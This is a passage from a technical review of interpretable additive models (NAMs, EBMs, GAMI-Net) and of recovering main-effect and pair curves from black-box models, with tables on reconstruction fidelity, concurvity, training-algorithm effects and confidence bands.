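|---|---|---|---|---|
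| Bicycle rentals (8) | 0.92, pairs | 0.91, pairs | 0.96, pairs | not trained |
| Californian house prices (8) | 0.86, pairs | 0.88, main | 0.89, pairs | 0.94, main |
| Census income (14) | 0.91, main | 0.94, main | 0.90, main | not trained |
| Electrical grid (12) | 0.89, pairs | 0.95, pairs | 0.99, pairs | 1.00, main |
| Diabetes (8) | 0.85, pairs | 0.99, pairs | 0.97, pairs | 1.00, main |
| Superconductors (81) | 0.86, main | 0.89, main | 0.88, main | not trained |

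Even when R² is high, a model's individual predictions can differ noticeably from those of its reconstruction. The typical gap is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the model's predictions. That is 10% of a standard deviation at an R² of 0.99, 24% at 0.94 and 39% at 0.85.

A NAM contains only single-feature curves, so perfect recovery would reach 1.00 with main effects alone. The estimator reached 1.00 on the grid and diabetes data but not on the house prices. An EBM contains no interactions beyond pairs, so perfect recovery would also reach 1.00 in the four rows where the estimator fitted pairs. The values there are 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.89, with house prices again the lowest.

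Geography probably makes house prices difficult for the estimator. It builds effects from polynomials, here up to degree 10, which smooth over sudden changes such as the jumps near the big cities that Agarwal and colleagues' NAM learned. Degree 4 was enough for an almost perfect reconstruction on the grid data, so those curves must be smooth. Ferrere and colleagues never went beyond degree 10 because they saw no further gain and higher degrees could make it harder to separate interactions from main effects.

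They attribute the values below 1 partly to interactions of three or more features, which the estimator leaves out, and partly to its simple density estimates and fitting procedure. They also argue that an explanation shouldn't aim for 1.00. Shapley values add up exactly to each prediction, which makes the Shapley curves in their plots noisy. This defence is reasonable for a black box with many small interactions, but weaker for a NAM, because the missing 6% on house prices was part of the model's real curves.

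The reconstruction R² measures the error of the summed curves, so it can stay high when errors in the individual curves cancel. In the bicycle data of Tan and colleagues, the actual and "feeling" temperatures were correlated at 0.988. Suppose we measure both in standard deviations, add a line with slope 1 to one curve and subtract the same line from the other. The predictions then change by an amount with a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.988) = 0.024. If the predictions have a variance of 1, the R² of an otherwise perfect reconstruction would fall only to about 0.98, although both curves would be badly wrong.

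An EBM's native and recovered curves can differ even if the recovery is perfect, because its pair tables may still contain some main effect, which the estimator would assign to the single-feature curves. A fair test would require purifying the EBM first.

### What the figures for black boxes mean

The reconstruction R² ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across the 12 fits for the XGBoost ensembles and neural networks, 5 of which used main effects alone. Ferrere and colleagues conclude that main effects and pairs capture most of the variation in the predictions, but they do not rule out higher-order interactions.

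The EBMs indicate roughly how much of the remainder is estimation error, because they have no higher-order interactions for the reconstruction to miss. On house prices, the reconstruction missed 14% of the variance for XGBoost and 11% for the EBM, so most of the 14% may be estimation error. On the grid data, it missed 11% for XGBoost but only 1% for the EBM, so higher-order interactions are a more likely explanation there. Averaged over the four datasets on which the estimator fitted pairs to both models, the reconstruction missed 12% for XGBoost and 5% for the EBM.

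The difference between 12% and 5% may include extra estimation error as well as higher-order interactions. The XGBoost ensembles had up to 100 trees with a depth of up to 10, while the EBMs used trees with at most three leaves. The ensembles' steps are probably more irregular, and if so, smooth polynomials would miss more of them.

The diabetes results need particular caution because some of the match could be overfitting, even though a selection step drops terms that add little. The estimator chose from 741 possible terms to fit only 768 cases, and it measured the R² on those same cases. Overfitting is less of a concern for the neural network. The paper's measure of how well interactions are separated from main effects ignores any pair effect with less than 1% of the variance, and it is exactly zero for this network. Presumably no pair reached 1%, so the R² of 0.99 must come mostly from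 eight single-feature curves.

On the census and superconductor data, the estimator fitted only main effects to every model. This left out the EBMs' pair terms, so we can't use these rows to measure estimation error for the EBMs. They do show that the EBMs were no closer to purely additive than the black boxes. On the census data, main effects reproduced 90% of the variance for the EBM, 91% for XGBoost and 94% for the neural network.

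### A random forest for stream health

Another figure for main effects comes from a random forest that Maloney, Buchanan and colleagues trained to predict the biological condition of small streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed, in *Explainable machine learning improves interpretability in the predictive modeling* (2022). The model uses climate, land use and watershed features to predict an index from 0 to 100, based on the small animals that live on the stream bed. The researchers wanted to estimate the condition of unsurveyed streams and to support restoration and management.

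Köhler and colleagues decomposed this forest with their surrogate, which is made of neural subnetworks. In slides from May 2026, they report that main effects account for 90.8% of the variance in the forest's predictions. Their main effects are the best additive approximation to the black box, so 0.908 is an estimate of the highest fidelity R² that any sum of single-feature curves could reach. In the table above, the black-box fits that used only main effects gave similar values, between 0.86 and 0.94.

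The slides also plot the curves for forest cover, development, barren land and precipitation next to partial dependence and ALE curves, but again give no measure of the distance between them. All three sets of curves describe the same forest model. The slides don't compare them with an additive model trained on the stream data.

We can get some idea of the reliability of the 90.8% from the method's tests on simulated data. Köhler and colleagues ran each test with 2,000 and with 5,000 cases. In the scenario with the strongest interactions, the estimated shares were:

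| Cases | Main effects | Pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51.1% | 41.2% | 92.3% |
| 5,000 | 50.2% | 47.5% | 97.7% |

The formula was the same in both tests, so the change in the total is estimation error. With fewer cases, the method probably assigned part of the pair effects to higher-order interactions. The share of main effects hardly changed, which is reassuring for the stream model. But dependence between features can make a model look more additive than it would on other data, and land-use features are usually dependent. For example, a watershed with more development tends to have less forest.

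### Different methods on the same black box

If two recovery methods give different curves for one black box, the native curves of an additive model cannot match both. Ferrere and colleagues compared their estimator with TreeHFD and TreeSHAP on the XGBoost ensembles. On the neural networks, they compared it with two Shapley methods, KernelSHAP, which works for any model, and DeepSHAP, which is specific to neural networks. For the effect of age on income, their estimator's curve for XGBoost agreed closely with TreeHFD's, especially at ages with many cases, and followed the middle of the TreeSHAP scatter.

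To measure the agreement, they ranked the features by the average absolute size of their contributions. The rank correlation with their own ranking, averaged over five datasets, was 0.91 for TreeSHAP and 0.93 for both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP. The lowest single value was 0.76, for TreeSHAP on the bicycle data.

These correlations are a rough measure. On house prices, all three comparisons gave 0.976, which for eight features means that two neighbouring features swapped places in each comparison. The sizes of the contributions agreed less well. For the neural network, latitude and longitude together made up 57% of the total importance according to the estimator, 52% according to KernelSHAP and 75% according to DeepSHAP. The two Shapley methods therefore differed more from each other than KernelSHAP did from the estimator, which the correlations don't reflect because they compare only the order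 of the features.

Feature rankings can also differ when the curves nearly match. In the XGBoost model of the grid data, the estimator gave the four most important features importances of 13.5% to 13.7% each, so tiny errors can change their order. Some differences in importance are not errors, because a Shapley value, unlike a main effect, includes a share of each interaction.

Tan and colleagues found a much larger disagreement on data from an online lender. They trained one neural network to predict a loan outcome, recovered curves from it by several methods, and used each set of curves as a standalone model.

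| Prediction from | Error on the true outcomes (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 1.91 |
| Distilled splines | 2.34 |
| Distilled trees | 2.35 |
| Partial dependence | 4.31 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 5.10 |

If one set of predictions is typically 2.35 from the truth and another is typically 5.10 from it, the two sets must typically differ by at least 5.10 − 2.35 = 2.75. The distilled trees and the averaged Shapley values therefore differed by more than the network's own typical error, although both explain the same network.

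On the loan data, the distilled splines and distilled trees had almost the same error, and their plots looked alike. The recovery method mattered much more, so a study that compares an EBM with an explained black box could reach different conclusions depending on the method it uses. On the bicycle data, the recovery methods had similar errors, with 0.98 for the distilled trees, 1.00 for partial dependence and 1.02 for averaged Shapley values. Similar errors don't prove that the curves are the same, but they give no sign of a large difference.

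### Native and recovered curves against a known formula

Ferrere and colleagues also plotted native and recovered curves together with the truth, in the three-feature test described earlier. The function is the sum of two main effects and one interaction. In simplified form, the main effects are

f₁(x₁) = 5x₁³ − 5x₁

f₂(x₂) = 3x₂² + 2x₂ − 1

The interaction is a combination of higher-degree polynomials in x₁ and x₂. The third feature has no effect. Each feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and every pair of features has a correlation of one sixth.

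The researchers trained a NAM, an EBM and an XGBoost ensemble on 10,000 simulated cases. They took the native curves from the NAM and the EBM, and recovered curves from the ensemble with TreeSHAP and TreeHFD. They applied KernelSHAP directly to the true function, so its curves contain no errors from a trained model. All the methods produced curves close to the true ones, with an effect near zero for the third feature. In a separate plot, their own estimator did the same when applied to the true function.

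This is direct evidence that an additive model's native curves can agree with curves from a separately trained black box. But agreement was easy in this test because, based on the formulas, the interaction accounts for only about 7% of the function's variance, so the methods had little variance to allocate differently.

The correlations could not cause much disagreement either. We can check this with the conditional plot, which attributes the effects of correlated features to one another. For x₁, it would add a line with a slope of 1/3 to a curve that ranges from −1.9 to 1.9. For x₃, it would add −x₃/3 from the effect of x₁ and +x₃/3 from the effect of x₂, which cancel. So even a method known to give effects to unused features would have passed the test on x₃.

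A second, harder version of the test uses features that are transformed normal variables with a correlation of 0.5 before the transformation, and their density violates the conditions of the paper's theorem. Ferrere and colleagues report that all the methods again tracked the true curves and gave x₃ almost no effect. As in the first version, they judged the curves by eye.

### How far apart the curves were

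The simulation by Tan and colleagues with no interactions lets us estimate the distance between native curves and those of a separate black box. Their formula is

F₁ = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^x₃ + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆ log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈)

The errors reported earlier were 0.02 for an additive model trained on the data, 0.12 for the large network's additive copy and 0.46 for the small network's.

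Tan and colleagues plotted the curves for x₄ and x₆. The additive model's native curves almost matched the formula. The large network's copy mostly matched it too but missed some of the more complicated parts, and the small network's copy was further off. Partial dependence gave similar curves for both networks, with the same errors of 0.12 and 0.46. The same distortions therefore appeared under two quite different recovery methods, which supports the earlier conclusion that the distortions came from the networks.

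If all the errors were measured on the same test cases, we can bound the distance between the native and recovered curves as we did for the loan data. The predictions of the additive model and the large network's copy must typically differ by between 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 and 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. For the small network's copy, the range is 0.44 to 0.48. The features in this simulation are independent, so differences in one feature's curve cannot cancel differences in another's, and no single centred curve can differ by more than the upper limit, on average over the data.

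Whether 0.14 is a small distance depends on the feature. The table gives the size of each true curve, calculated from the formula.

| Feature | Standard deviation of its curve | Share of the variance of F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.73 | 53% |
| x₈ | 1.20 | 25% |
| x₃ | 0.78 | 11% |
| x₇ | 0.56 | 5.5% |
| x₂ | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| x₄ | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| x₆ | 0.27 | 1.3% |
| x₅ | 0.05 | 0.04% |

A difference of 0.14 would hardly be visible for x₁, but it would be about half the whole effect of x₄ and almost three times that of x₅. With the small network, the difference could be as large as 0.48, which exceeds the entire effect of four of the eight features (x₂, x₄, x₅ and x₆).

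A summary figure for the whole model would not show that one feature's curve is wrong. If the errors are on the formula's own scale, the small network's copy still has an R² of about 0.96 on the true outcomes, although its curve for x₄ is visibly wrong. Omitting that curve would lose only 1.5% of the variance. In reconstructions of real black boxes, the missing 1% to 15% could likewise include most of a minor feature's effect.

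An even more extreme case is a simulated scenario from Köhler and colleagues in which main effects account for 98% of the variance, mainly because the formula includes −x₃³ and x₃ ranges from −3 to 3. Before orthogonalisation, the −x₃³ term had a variance of about 104, while the x₁ term, cos(2x₁), had a variance of about 0.5. An explanation could get the x₁ curve completely wrong and still account for almost the same share of the variance in the predictions.

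## Why do the curves differ when the predictions are equally good?

An additive model's accuracy depends on the sum of its curves, so two models can predict equally well and still have different curves for the same feature. The curves can differ because features carry overlapping information, because a pair surface contains part of a feature's own effect, because training algorithms tend to produce different shapes, or because the sample is small.

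### Effects that can move between correlated features

Suppose the outcome is simply x₁, and a second feature x₂ has a correlation of r with it. Both features average zero and have a variance of 1. The correct model gives x₁ a slope of 1 and x₂ a flat curve. Now consider the models

(1 − c)·x₁ + c·r·x₂

Their squared error averages c²(1 − r²). With r = 0.9, we can halve the slope of x₁ (c = 0.5) and lose less than 5% of the variance. The same change loses 0.6% with r = 0.988, and nothing if the features are identical.

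The general name for this problem is concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) says it occurs when a function hᵢ of one feature nearly equals a sum of functions hⱼ of the others. For any number Δ, we can then add Δ·hᵢ to that feature's curve and subtract Δ·hⱼ from each of the other curves, and the predictions barely change.

How far a curve can be wrong depends on the strength of the dependence. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a limit for additive models with two groups of inputs, which we can apply to one feature and all the others:

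average squared error of the curve ≤ (average squared error of the predictions, without noise) / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of the feature can have with any function of the other features. The limit assumes that the true relationship is additive. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed, ρ equals r and the example above reaches the limit exactly. At ρ = 0.9, a curve's squared error can be about five times that of the predictions.

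The problem can occur even when the features themselves are uncorrelated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew x₁ from a standard normal distribution, set x₂ = |x₁| and used x₂ as the outcome. The two features have zero correlation, but a V-shaped curve for x₁ predicts the outcome as well as a straight line for x₂. A neural additive model trained on these data used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

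Very flexible curves can create the same ambiguity even when the features are independent. If every case has a different value of x₁, a large enough subnetwork for x₁ can reproduce any pattern over the training cases, including one that comes from x₂. Because more data can resolve this ambiguity, Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish it from the ambiguity caused by dependence in the population.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with seven features, taken from Kovács, in which the outcome depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆. But x₅ is the square of x₃ plus a little noise. They trained neural additive models on two sets of three features:

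| Features used | Test error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₅, x₆ | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| x₁, x₃, x₆ | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

Random noise alone gives an error of 0.5, so both models are nearly as good as possible. One has a curve for x₅ and the other has a curve for x₃, but their errors differ by about as much as the error varies between training runs.

The same limit helps to explain the bicycle-rental test of Tan and colleagues, in which a change tied to the actual temperature also put a bump in the curve for the "feeling" temperature. The two temperatures have a correlation of 0.988, which makes the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) at least 42. For humidity, which they used for comparison, the strongest correlation alone gives a factor of only 1.14.

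We could test whether the network itself used both temperatures by changing one and holding the other fixed, but the resulting combinations hardly ever occur. The same ambiguity would arise with an additive model trained directly on the altered rentals, since nothing in its formula gives priority to the actual temperature.

### What a concurvity penalty costs

Training has to settle on one of the nearly equivalent solutions. The output penalty in neural additive models tends to divide an effect evenly between similar features. Siems and colleagues do the opposite, with a penalty that pushes the contributions apart. They add λ·R to the training loss, where R is the average size of the correlation between two features' contributions, taken over all pairs of features:

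R = average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method works for any additive model that gradient descent can train, such as neural additive models, but not for standard EBMs.

In one test, the outcome was x₁, and x₂ was an exact copy of x₁. The models used both features without the penalty but relied mostly on one with it. Across 40 random initialisations, the penalised models did not consistently favour either feature. When the correlation between the features was 0.9 instead, they more often picked x₁, the correct one.

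Siems and colleagues then trained neural additive models on Californian house prices from 60 random initialisations, with and without the penalty. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other. The penalty made both curves nearly flat but hardly changed the curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features. The average test error (RMSE) rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, a 22% increase in squared error, though the paper describes accuracy as still high.

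The penalised curves also varied between runs. Across the 60 runs, the distributions of importance for longitude and latitude each had two separate peaks, because the penalty encourages a model to rely on one correlated feature over another. An analyst who trained only one of these models would see clean curves and no sign that another run might have relied on a different feature.

A stronger objection is that the true contributions may be correlated. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the features are normal with a correlation of 0.9. The correct curves are two lines with a slope of 1, and their contributions have a correlation of 0.9, which the penalty discourages. If we require uncorrelated contributions, the best model drops x₂ and gives x₁ a slope of 1.9. It still explains 95% of the variance, but a reader would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter. Pfeuffer and colleagues make the more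 general point that penalties of this kind change which effect the model estimates.

Uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to data from min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, where the features had a correlation of 0.9. As they strengthened the penalty, the correlation between the contributions fell, but a nonlinear dependence remained, and it was still hard to tell what each feature contributed.

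### Effects that sit in pair terms

In a model with pair terms, an effect can also move between a curve and a surface. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) compared three such models. The EBM keeps its curves frozen while it fits the surfaces, whereas GAMI-Net retrains its curves with the surfaces and penalises overlap between them. The third, GAMI-Lin-T, was a new method that Hu and colleagues developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It boosts small trees with a linear fit in each leaf, alternating between main effects and pairs for several rounds, and then purifies the result.

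The researchers simulated 30 features. Ten affected the outcome, ten had no effect but were correlated with the first ten, and ten were independent of both groups. The table gives the average squared error on test cases for three formulas whose interactions involve at most two features, using datasets of 500,000 cases. Noise alone accounts for an error of 0.25.

| Formula | Correlation | EBM | GAMI-Net | GAMI-Lin-T |
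|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 weak products | 0 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.261 |
| 45 weak products | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.266 | 0.270 |
| Eight mixed interactions | 0 | 0.261 | 0.257 | 0.258 |
| Eight mixed interactions | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.311 | 0.260 |
| Four interactions, two with sine waves | 0 | 0.263 | 0.256 | 0.260 |
| Four interactions, two with sine waves | 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.445 | 0.271 |

With independent features, the three models are almost equally accurate and their curves are similar. With correlated features, the EBM is less accurate than the other two because its frozen curves already include part of the interaction effects. In the last two formulas, both the EBM and GAMI-Net also lose accuracy because the FAST ranking misses some true pairs.

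Frozen curves can be wrong even for a feature that does not interact with any other. In a fourth formula, the ninth feature has no effect below zero and a rising effect above it. The EBM's curve turned slightly upwards below zero, while the other two models' curves were correctly flat. The ninth feature is correlated with features that do interact, so the first stage can attribute some of the effect of their interactions to it. The upturn remained with 500,000 cases, so a small sample did not cause it.

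These errors came with worse predictions, which might have alerted an analyst. On home-mortgage data, the models predicted about equally well, so an analyst would have had no such warning. Hu and colleagues used a million observations and more than 50 features to predict whether a loan would run into trouble, such as bankruptcy or payments 180 days late. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a troubled loan a higher score than an untroubled one. It was 0.853 for the EBM, 0.850 for GAMI-Net and 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across random splits of the data.

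The importance of the forecast horizon, the time between the latest account information and the date of the prediction, differed between the models. It ranked seventh among the main effects in GAMI-Lin-T and tenth in GAMI-Net, and was outside the top ten in the EBM. Its curve was flatter in the EBM and GAMI-Net than in GAMI-Lin-T. In those two models, the rest of the slope was in the surface for the interaction between horizon and early delinquency, an indicator of a few months of missed payments. For loans without early delinquency, that surface rose with the horizon in both models but was almost flat in GAMI-Lin-T.

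We can check which version is a pure interaction. Early delinquency applied to 7.7% of the observations. A purified pair surface must average zero at every horizon, so the values for the other 92.3% must be about 12 times smaller than those for the delinquent loans and have the opposite sign. Their line should therefore be nearly flat, and the rising line must contain some main effect. Purifying the EBM would move that effect back into the main-effect curve.

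### The training algorithm

Even without pairs, learners of the same additive form have different preferences. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine kinds of additive model on ten classification datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The datasets had between 457 and 284,807 cases and between 6 and 57 features. The models included

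- an EBM that visits the features in strict rotation, and a greedy version, EBM-BF, that always improves the most useful feature,
- boosted trees with a single cut each, trained with XGBoost,
- smooth splines,
- FLAM, which penalises differences between neighbouring values and so produces flat stretches.

Chang and colleagues use two measures that go beyond accuracy. One of them, feature density, describes how widely a model spreads its predictions over the features. To compute it, they start from the intercept, add back the most useful remaining curve at each step, and record how quickly the error falls. A value near 0 means that the model relies on very few features, and a value near 50 means that all features contribute about equally.

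The other measure, worst-case fidelity, is how closely an algorithm recovers the true curves, rather than how closely it matches a black box. Chang and colleagues fitted five kinds of additive model to real data, treated each fitted model as the truth, and drew new labels from it. They then trained every algorithm on the new labels and measured the distance between its curves and the true ones. For each of the five truths, the best algorithm scores 100 and the worst scores 0. An algorithm's result for a dataset is the lowest of its five scores. The table gives averages over ten datasets for AUC and feature density, and over six for worst-case fidelity.

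| Model | AUC (%) | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, strict rotation | 86.6 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Single-cut trees (XGBoost) | 86.6 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 86.5 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 86.4 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Greedy EBM (EBM-BF) | 86.2 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

The first four models differ by 0.2 points in AUC, but their curves can lead to opposite conclusions. On the COMPAS data about reoffending in Broward County, Florida, race had a strong effect in the splines and almost none in the greedy EBM. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.5%, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs. When correlated features share an effect, greedy boosting tends to assign it to the strongest one, so an effect of race can end up in the curves of features that correlate with it. The curves for length of stay also differed between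 FLAM and the splines, with no effect in one model and a steadily growing effect in the other.

Chang and colleagues also argue that greedy models can predict especially poorly for small groups. On census income data, the greedy EBM's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other". On the COMPAS data, the loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants, who are too few for a firm conclusion.

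InterpretML now takes mostly greedy steps, so a default EBM may behave more like the greedy model in the table than like the one Chang and colleagues recommend, although the two greedy procedures are not identical.

Whether a model tends to fit jumps or smooth curves also affects which patterns an analyst finds. In intensive-care data, the tree-based curves for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, while the splines were too smooth to follow the dips. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they drew new labels from a smooth spline model, the tree-based learners still produced a drop near 175 and a jump near 225. The treatment explanation is plausible, but the curve alone is weak evidence for it, because at least part of the pattern may come from the algorithm or the distribution of blood pressures.

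*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares four kinds of model on Californian house prices: a neural additive model, separate networks fitted in turn to one another's residuals, a single shared network read one feature at a time, and averaged ensembles of single-cut trees. When plotted, their curves nearly coincided wherever there were many cases, including the irregular curves for latitude and longitude, and separated only in the sparse tails.

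This seems to conflict with the unstable curves of Siems and colleagues, who used the same census data. The choice of features probably explains much of the difference. Siems and colleagues used totals, such as the numbers of bedrooms, households and people in a district, which all grow with its size. Di Cecco used averages, such as rooms per household, which are less correlated. Average rooms and average bedrooms still had a correlation above 0.8. Di Cecco warns that agreement on their curves may partly reflect a shared bias toward smooth shapes.

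### Error bands and what they cover

Even with a fixed algorithm and independent features, a new sample would give a somewhat different curve. An EBM's default error bars show the spread between models fitted to random 85% subsets of the data, called outer bags. These subsets overlap heavily, so the models resemble one another more than models fitted to separate samples would. For a simple average, the spread between such subsets is √(0.15/0.85), or 42%, of the true standard error. Boosted curves are more complicated than averages, but their error bars are probably too narrow for the same reason.

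A more standard method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and refits the model to each. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated additive data with 1,000 cases, using 250 refits per model. Intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 29% of the time with 5 features and 51% with 20, probably because refitting measures how much the model varies but not the errors that all the refits share.

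Their alternative changes the training. An ordinary EBM adds up its trees, while theirs keeps a running average of them:

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) · old curve + (λ/b) · new tree

Here b is the number of the current round and λ is the learning rate. As the rounds continue, the curve settles down to a fixed weighted sum of the observed outcomes. If rₖ(x) is the list of weights for feature k at the value x, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the standard error of the curve at x is σ·‖rₖ(x)‖, where ‖rₖ(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The 95% band is

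curve ± 1.96 · σ · ‖rₖ(x)‖

In the simplest version, averaging shrinks the curve, so the method has to scale it and the band back up. A second version avoids this by leaving out a feature's earlier trees when fitting that feature's next tree. Since all cases in a bin get the same weights, the time to compute a band depends on the number of bins, not the number of cases.

In the same simulations, the second version's intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time. They were also much wider than the bootstrap's (2.61 against 0.39 with 5 features), and the model predicted less accurately (an RMSE of 0.66 against 0.51). These figures are for the whole prediction. For single curves, Fang and colleagues show good coverage on one simulated formula with four features. The bands apply only to the modified model, so an analyst cannot use them for an already trained EBM.

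For neural additive models, the usual method is to train an ensemble and plot every member's curves. If the members differ only in their random initialisation, as in the experiment of Siems and colleagues, the spread omits the variation that would come from training on different samples. A Bayesian variant, LA-NAM, uses a Laplace approximation, which represents uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution centred on their trained values. Zhang and colleagues note that this approximation treats the weights of different subnetworks as independent. The resulting bands therefore cannot show that one curve might be higher if another were lower, which is the main uncertainty when features are correlated.

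Ensembles can miss this uncertainty too. If two features are identical and the output penalty is on, every member will tend to split the effect evenly between them. The band will then be narrow, even though any other split would fit the data equally well.

Fang and colleagues' bands rest on assumptions that exclude most of the other causes of disagreement. The true function must be additive and free of jumps, the noise must be equally large everywhere, and the features must not overlap too much. The theory covers numerical outcomes and models without pair terms. Its guarantee applies to each point on a curve separately, so a 95% band may miss the true curve somewhere more than 5% of the time.

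### Checks on a single curve

A reader with access to the model and its data can test a curve in several ways before relying on it.

1. Count the cases beneath the part of the curve that matters. The sparse tails are where even Di Cecco's four learners disagreed.
2. Train an additive model to predict the feature's contribution, fᵢ(xᵢ), from the other features. If its R² is 0.9, we can halve the curve, let the other features compensate, and lose only 2.5% of the curve's own variance. Unlike a table of correlations, this check can also detect nonlinear dependence.
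3. Remove the features that predict the contribution best, and retrain. If accuracy hardly changes but the curve does, the data support more than one account. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several such models instead of a single one.
4. Purify the model, then read the curve together with every pair surface that includes the feature.
5. Train a learner with different preferences, such as splines beside an EBM. Agreement is most informative where cases are plentiful and the feature depends little on the others.
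6. For a surprising jump, smooth the curve, draw new outcomes from the smoothed model and retrain. If the jump comes back, the original data are not needed to explain it.

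## What is lost when only main effects are kept?

Keeping only main effects can lose accuracy or information. An additive model's curves describe it completely, but a model with interactions may predict better. Describing a black box by its main effects doesn't change its predictions, but the description leaves out part of how the model works. Both losses occurred when Ferrere and colleagues modelled Californian house prices. Their neural additive model predicted less accurately than their neural network, and main effects missed 12% of the variance in the network's predictions.

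In theory, fitting a model without interactions loses as much as dropping the interactions from a trained black box. Suppose the features are independent, the true relationship contains interactions, and data is unlimited. An additive model then learns the true main effects, and its squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by the variance of the interactions. A black box that learned the relationship perfectly would avoid this error, but its main effects alone would leave the same variance unexplained. In practice the two losses differ, because a black box can miss real interactions or learn spurious ones. An additive model also has less to estimate, so it can be more accurate on a small dataset.

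### How effects cancel

If a model predicts x₁·x₂, and each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, both main effects are flat and explain none of the variance. Each feature's effect is positive when the other is +1 and negative when the other is −1, so the effects cancel on average. Switching either feature always changes the prediction by 2, yet its curve is as flat as that of a feature the model ignores.

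Cancellation is usually partial. Suppose the model predicts 0.5x₁ + x₁·x₂. Raising x₁ from −1 to +1 changes the prediction by +3 when x₂ is +1 and by −1 when x₂ is −1. The main-effect curve rises by 1, the average of the two, so it has the wrong direction for half of all cases. If the coefficient of x₁ is a positive number a instead of 0.5, main effects explain a²/(a² + 1) of the variance, which is 20% in this example. The curve has the wrong direction for half the cases whenever a is below 1, or equivalently when main effects explain less than half of the variance.

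An interaction can also disappear from one feature's curve and remain in the other's. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example with three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

y = x₁² + log|x₂| · sin(πx₃/2)

The sine is positive for half of the values of x₃ and negative for the other half, so the effect of x₂ averages out and its curve is flat. But log|x₂| averages −1, so x₃ keeps a main effect of −sin(πx₃/2). According to the formula, main effects can explain at most 54% of the variance: 46% from x₃, 8% from x₁ and none from x₂. On 1,000 simulated cases, an EBM reached an R² of 0.53 without pair terms, close to the limit for main effects, and 0.97 with them.

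### The day of the week in bicycle rentals

Something similar happens in the bicycle-rental data of Ferrere and colleagues. The table gives the second feature's importance, which is the average absolute size of its contributions as a percentage of the total for all eight features:

| Model | Main effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1.5% | 9.9% (TreeSHAP) |
| Neural network | 2.1% | 10.2% (KernelSHAP), 8.7% (DeepSHAP) |

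The second feature is almost certainly the day of the week. The importance tables give only feature numbers, but the paper lists the features as hour, weekday, holiday, season, apparent temperature, humidity, wind speed and weather. The first feature has about half of the total importance, which is consistent with it being the hour.

For the boosted trees, weekday ranks seventh of eight features by main effects and third by TreeSHAP. The other features stay in the same order, so the low rank correlation of 0.76 on these data is due to weekday alone.

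The probable cause is an interaction with the hour. The 2026 paper with the logarithm example also fitted a model to bicycle rentals, using a version of the data that marks working days. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. At 10 am, it subtracts 107 on a working day and adds 12 on a day off. In this part of the model, a working day has 368 more rentals than a day off at 8 am, but 119 fewer at 10 am. Averaging over the hours cancels much of the difference, so the day has a small main effect. The hour still has a large main effect because rentals are low at night on every day of the week.

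A single curve for the hour would also be misleading. Because five days in seven are working days, it would show about +141 at 8 am, which is too low for working days and has the wrong sign for days off.

Shapley values reveal the importance of weekday because they include a share of each interaction, and taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative values from canceling. They don't show which feature weekday interacts with. Noise also increases an average of absolute values, so the 10% may be somewhat too high. But three Shapley methods on two models gave similar figures, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

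### What main effects leave out of a black box

Tan and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost on five datasets by distilling a large neural network into simpler models and testing their predictions against the true outcomes. The table gives RMSE (lower is better) or AUC in percent (higher is better).

| Predictor | Bicycles (RMSE) | Loans (RMSE) | Telescope (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO credit (AUC) |
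|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| Distilled main effects | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| Distilled main effects and pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |
| Distilled decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.44 | 79.38 | 78.19 |
| Distilled linear model | 1.39 | 3.45 | 86.91 | 82.06 | 79.16 |

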